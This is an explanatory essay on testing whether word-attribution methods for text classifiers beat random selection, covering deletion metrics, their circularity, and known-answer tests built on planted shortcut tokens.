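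A gap that survives these checks shows that the ranking is better than random selection, which is a low bar. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) tested five attribution methods on a RoBERTa model that classifies movie-review sentences. They deleted words in ranked order and averaged the effect on the model's output over all steps. They also used beam search to look for the order with the best combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The last column shows how much of the gap between the random score and the beam-search score each method closes.

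| Order | Comprehensiveness | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0% |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 21% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 59% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 75% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 89% |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 100% |

All five methods beat random order, but the gradient ranking achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. A ranking can therefore beat random order and still be mostly wrong.

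Deletion tests also don't measure whether the sizes of the scores are right. Zhou and Shah prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on how an attribution ranks the words. In the additive sentence, where "dull", "lifeless" and "plot" have weights of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3, an attribution that scored them 50, 49 and 1 would have the same excess as the correct one at every budget. But it would wrongly suggest that "dull" and "lifeless" matter almost equally.

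*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) explains classifiers that take a majority vote over many randomly masked copies of a text. It scores each word by the fraction of copies containing it that vote for the final label, divided by the number of words in the text. If 90% of the copies of a 20-word text vote for the label, a word with no influence scores about 0.045, which is also the average score, whereas its Shapley value would be zero. Wang and Jia accept this because people often care more about how words rank by importance than about their exact scores, and because the common metrics use only the ranking.

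An explanation can beat random selection without giving reasons a person would accept. For example, an attribution that ranks "Posting" first could beat random on the newsgroup classifier. An attribution can beat random even if the classifier has learned nothing. Crothers and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations of untrained models scored well above random masking. Some words happen to change an untrained model's output more than others, and an attribution can identify them.

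### When both arms do about the same damage

A gap near zero counts against the explanation only if a good explanation could have produced a larger one.

| Possible cause | Further test |
|---|---|
| Too few texts or random draws | See whether the confidence interval includes gaps large enough to matter |
| Redundant words, such as "dull" and "lifeless" | Delete more words, and measure sufficiency |
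| Weak edits, because the important words have no damaging replacement | Mask or delete the same words instead |
| A ceiling, because random edits already change most labels | Lower the budget, or track the class score |
| A label that edits can hardly change, such as "not toxic" | Track the class score, and analyze each class separately |
| Early edits that change which words matter | Recompute the attribution after each edit |
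| Evidence spread evenly over the text | Search for the most damaging set of words, which should do little better than random |
| An unfaithful attribution | Run the same search, which should do much better than the attribution |

The search shows how large the gap could have been. Suppose random edits lower the probability by 0.10 and guided edits lower it by 0.11. If a search finds a set of the same size that lowers it by 0.60, the attribution has missed words that matter. If the best set lowers it by only 0.12, no ranking could have done much better with that budget and edit rule.

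A search can also succeed by finding edits that confuse the classifier, as the random search by Hase and colleagues probably did. Zhou and Shah looked for this problem in the explanations they found by search and saw no strong evidence of it. Running the search on a classifier trained on masked text as well would make the result easier to trust.

Even when the search does much better, the attribution may be accurate about something narrower, as leave-one-out is about single deletions of redundant words.

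### When guided edits do less damage

A single result below random, such as gradient order's on SNLI, may be due to chance. But a ranking that reliably does worse than random must contain information that the test uses in the wrong direction, because an uninformative ranking would match random on average.

If guided deletion does worse than random, the simplest reason is a sign error. The code may sort the words from lowest to highest score, or compute the explanation for the wrong class, so that guided deletion removes the evidence against the predicted label. In that case, reversing the order should beat random selection.

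Redundancy and a ranking with the wrong sign can both produce this pattern. Redundancy did so with three deletions in leave-one-out order. Testing a single deletion distinguishes the two causes, because leave-one-out does well at that point, while a ranking with the wrong sign already does badly.

Correct Shapley values can also do worse than random selection. A loan application example from Shanklin and colleagues also works as a deletion test. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 each for history and credit use, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries.

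Removing the top two factors, delinquency and inquiries, lowers the score by 5.5. The average over all six pairs is 6.08, because four of the pairs contain exactly one of the interacting factors, and removing one is enough to eliminate the interaction's full contribution of 4. The best pairs lower the score by 7. Reversing the order means removing the bottom two factors, which lowers the score by only 4. When an order and its reverse both lower the score by less than random selection does on average, interactions are a more likely cause than a sign error.

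The test itself can also produce a misleading gap. In ROAR, guided removal can reveal the label to the retrained classifier, which makes a good ranking look worse than random.

### Comparing two explanation methods

A method that significantly beats random selection isn't necessarily better than one that doesn't. Suppose method A beats random selection by 10 points and method B by 6, each with a standard error of 4. The 95% interval for A runs from 2 to 18 and excludes zero, while the interval for B runs from −2 to 14 and includes it. If the two estimates were independent, the 4-point difference between the methods would have a standard error of 5.7 and an interval from −7 to 15, so either method could be better.

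Experimenters who want to compare two methods should subtract one method's damage from the other's on each text and test that difference. The random baseline's average cancels in this subtraction, so they don't need it for this comparison. Both methods must use the same budget and edit rule, and the choice of edit rule can determine which method does better.

### Circular tests

Ju, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) that an editing test is itself an attribution method, because it measures how important words are by changing them and recording the effect. With a budget of one deletion, the test is exactly leave-one-out. In their view, such tests measure how similar two attribution methods are, not how faithful either one is.

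The circularity is complete when experimenters judge leave-one-out by single deletions. Leave-one-out ranks "dull" first because deleting it lowers the score the most, and the test then deletes "dull" and finds a large drop. The excess over random can't be negative on any text, so a positive result is no evidence that the ranking reflects anything more than single deletions. Zhou and Shah prove the same point formally. Leave-one-out gets the best possible score on two published metrics: whether deleting the top word changes the label, and how well the scores correlate with the effects of single deletions. (With more than two classes, the largest fall in score doesn't always change the label, so the first result holds strictly only for two.)

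A good reply to the charge of circularity is that some explanations are meant to report deletion effects. If a leave-one-out score of 2.0 for "dull" means only that the classifier's score falls by 2.0 without the word, deleting the word is the right way to check it. Zhou and Shah go further, arguing that every metric defines an explanation, the one that scores highest on it, and that every explanation method defines a metric on which it scores best, such as closeness to its own output. If comprehensiveness measured the quality of an explanation, they argue, researchers should search directly for the most comprehensive explanation instead of inventing methods and hoping they score well.

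I find this reply convincing for the narrow claim, but it doesn't justify the broader claim that the classifier called the review negative because of "dull". The circularity also weakens as the budget grows, since leave-one-out never measures the effect of deleting several words together. Leave-one-out fails on redundant words, which shows that deleting three words does test its explanations.

A deletion test comes close to checking what LIME estimates, since LIME also removes words. Gradients describe the effect of much smaller changes than deleting a word. This difference may partly explain why LIME did so much better than gradients in the comparison by Zhou and Shah.

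Ju and colleagues show how much the edit rule can matter. They compared leave-one-out, input marginalization and HEDGE on a BERT sentiment classifier. HEDGE scores a span of text by replacing all other words with padding tokens and measuring how far the prediction is from the decision boundary. Higher scores are better in every row of this table.

| Edit rule | Leave-one-out | Input marginalization | HEDGE |
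|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the top words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace the top words with BERT's suggestions | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replace the low-ranked words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method did best under the rule most like its own, and the tests by Pham and colleagues showed the same bias. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare methods quantitatively.

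That conclusion seems too strong. Leave-one-out beat HEDGE under both deletion and replacement, so its advantage doesn't depend on one rule. The padding test measures something different, closer to sufficiency, and HEDGE may be better at finding words that are enough on their own. The 0.013 gap between input marginalization and leave-one-out under replacement is harder to trust, because it reverses when the rule changes.

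### Human reasons and unstable explanations

Ju and colleagues also warn against judging an attribution by whether it agrees with human reasoning. They trained a BERT model on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, and it answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases, and its confidence usually fell by less than 0.1.

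A faithful explanation of many of those answers might give the question little weight, and a human judge would probably mark that explanation wrong. But the experiment doesn't prove that the model didn't use the questions when it had them. The document and answer options may have contained redundant evidence, so removing the question could change little even if the model normally used it.

When a text is reworded slightly, the classifier may start to rely on different words even if the label stays the same. A faithful attribution should then change too, so researchers who call an attribution method unreliable because its scores change a lot in such a stability test may be wrong.

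To show that this can happen, Ju and colleagues built a model in two parts. One part selects 20% of the words in a movie review, and the other classifies the review from those words alone. They used a version of TextFooler to look for rewordings that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible. With up to 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the reviews had a rewording whose selected words did not overlap with the original selection. With up to 20% replaced, 50.5% of the reviews did.

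These are worst cases from a deliberate search, in an unusual kind of model, so they don't show how often ordinary rewording has this effect. They are still relevant to guided edits because, if the first few synonyms change which words the classifier relies on, a ranking computed on the original text is out of date for later edits, and a correct explanation can lose its advantage over random selection.

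### Choosing a criterion by use

The proof by Shanklin and colleagues that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can reverse each other's rankings also covers a third criterion, infidelity, which checks whether the scores predict how the output changes:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attribution scores, $I$ is a random change to the input, and $\phi^\top I$ is the fall in the class score that the attribution predicts. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower values are better. Unlike the deletion tests above, it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

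Their example has four features and a full score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity uses these single removals, while the other two criteria keep or remove each attribution's top two features.

| Attribution scores | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
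| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion prefers a different attribution. The one in the top row matches the single removals exactly, so its infidelity is zero, but it is worse than random on sufficiency. Keeping only its top two features lowers the score by 19, whereas keeping a random pair lowers it by at most 16.8 on average. (Four of the six pairs have scores of 1, 5, 6 and 7, and the others can't be negative.)

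Real texts produce such reversals too. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives the example of "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", which a convolutional network classified as positive. Of four explanations, LIME's ranked best by the share of words that had to be deleted before the label changed, and worst by sufficiency. Leave-one-out had the opposite result.

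Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement can't settle such disagreements, because the criteria test different claims. A highlighted set of words can mean that the prediction depends on those words or that they are enough to produce it. A list of scores can be a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking, or a way of selecting the top few words. The form of an explanation doesn't determine which claim it makes, so people have to choose a criterion based on what they will use the explanation for.

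Their main case is the notice US lenders must send giving the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with Shapley values, by comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the approval threshold, since the notice should help applicants see where they fell short. The Wells Fargo illustration used a much stronger applicant, at the favorable 75th percentile on every measure.

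The loan example above shows why the choice of ranking also matters. A notice based on Shapley values would name delinquency and inquiries. If the lender's record of credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this, but it would fail when either of two faults is enough for a penalty, because correcting only one would change nothing. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open.

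Someone whose post a text classifier has blocked may want to know which word to change, which requires testing single edits. A developer looking for leaked headers may care more about whether "Posting" is enough to produce the label, which requires testing sufficiency. In both cases, random selection should be tested by the same criterion as guided selection.

### Using random explanations to test the metrics

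Chan and colleagues use random explanations for the opposite purpose. Instead of assuming that a metric is sound and testing an explanation, they assume that explanations from established methods are usually better than random ones and test the metric. They call the result diagnosticity:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

This is the probability that metric $F$ prefers explanation $u$ to explanation $v$, given that $u$ is more faithful. For $u$, they used LIME, leave-one-out, and two versions each of gradients and integrated gradients. For $v$, they gave every token a random score between 0 and 1. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers. The table shows the average share of pairs in which each metric preferred $u$.

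| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Share of words deleted before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last metric's score of 8.1% makes it look worse than it is, because deleting one word rarely changes the label and most pairs therefore tie. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need only five edited versions of each text.

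The figure of 76.7% has two very different interpretations. If every method's explanation was better than the random one it was paired with, comprehensiveness was wrong about 23% of the time. If comprehensiveness was always right when one explanation was better and at chance when the two were equally good, about 47% of the methods' explanations were no better than random. Chan and colleagues show that a small share of pairs in which the explanation is no better than random would have little effect on their estimate, but they have no way to measure that share, so the same experiment can't validate both the metric and the explanations.

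Diagnosticity also varies between studies. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) found an average diagnosticity of 0.529 for soft comprehensiveness and 0.462 for soft sufficiency, compared with 0.394 and 0.349 for the versions that remove whole tokens. The last two figures are about half what Chan and colleagues found for similar metrics, so a metric's diagnosticity in one setup is a poor guide to its diagnosticity in another.

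One way to avoid the assumption is to create explanations whose faithfulness is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this for natural-language explanations by editing a model.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can test an attribution method by planting words that decide the label and checking whether the method ranks them first. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) developed a procedure for doing this with text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*

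1. Choose a rule, such as one made-up token for positive texts and another for negative ones.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and set the labels by the rule. Add these copies to the original training data.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts with planted tokens. The first should be right almost every time and the second should do no better than guessing.
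5. Compute attributions for the first classifier and see where the planted tokens rank.

Step 4 is essential because planting a word doesn't guarantee that the classifier uses it. In these experiments, the classifiers trained on mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 50% for those trained on the original data.

The table shows results for an LSTM on IMDB reviews, where a token decides the label only if a second planted token is also present.

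| Ranking | Planted tokens in the top two | Average rank needed to find both |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 161 |
| Gradient times input | 35% | 212 |
| Size of the gradient | 50% | 22 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 66% | 82 |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 112 |

All four methods easily beat random order in the top two places. A baseline that perturbed two random tokens would probably have shown this too, but it could not have shown that even the best method missed 29% of the tokens. Gradient times input, which multiplies each word's gradient by its embedding, also had to go further down its ranking than random order did to find both tokens. It may often have scored one of them as evidence against the label.

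The sign of a gradient can be unreliable in BERT. When a single planted token decided the label of a short movie review, ranking tokens by gradient size put that token first in 99% of reviews. Ranking them by the average of the same derivatives, with signs kept, put it first in only 41%, and its average rank was 12. These reviews have about 20 words, so a token that came first 41% of the time and last otherwise would have almost exactly that average rank. The averaged gradients may therefore be backwards in most reviews. They should still easily beat random selection with a budget of one token, because random selection would find the planted token only about 5% of the time. One of the six methods that Chan and colleagues assumed to be better than random averages gradients in this way, and another averages integrated gradients.

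Wang and Jia also used planted words. They trained classifiers to associate a meaningless trigger word with one class, and inserted it three times into each test text. The table shows the share of triggers in each method's top ten words, along with a rough estimate, based on average text lengths, for a random ranking.

| Dataset | Random (estimate) | LIME | Shapley values | EnsembleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
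| SST-2 | 42% | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| AG News | 22% | 28% | 94% | 98% |
| IMDB | 5% | 9% | 61% | 93% |

LIME found half the triggers on SST-2, but random selection would have found about 42%, so a random baseline is necessary even when the triggers are known. The comparison also favors EnsembleSHAP, because EnsembleSHAP explains the whole vote, while LIME and the Shapley values explain the underlying classifier that labels each masked copy. LIME's poor result here may be due more to how Wang and Jia applied it than to LIME in general. When Bastings and colleagues tested BERT, the type of model that Wang and Jia used, LIME ranked a single planted token first in up to 98% of short reviews.

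Planted words can also expose weaknesses in deletion tests. On SST-2, EnsembleSHAP's top five words included 97.5% of the triggers, but deleting the top 20% of words (also about five) changed the label in only 65.5% of reviews. Many of the reviews probably belonged to the trigger's class already, so their labels were correct and stayed the same when the triggers were deleted. The deletion score alone would have greatly understated how well EnsembleSHAP ranked the triggers.

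A planted-word test needs no edits to the text once the classifier is trained, so ceiling effects and weak replacements can't hide a good ranking. But the classifier is built for the test and follows simpler rules than most real classifiers. The results also don't transfer reliably. Ranking tokens by gradient size found at least 87% of the planted tokens under every rule and dataset with BERT, but only about half in most of the tests with the LSTM. Later work still uses shortcuts as test cases. For example, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) compares LIME and integrated gradients with a new method based on the attention heads that respond to a shortcut.

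An auditor could use planted words to choose an attribution method for a particular architecture, then run the random comparison on the classifier in use, where nobody knows which words a correct explanation would select.
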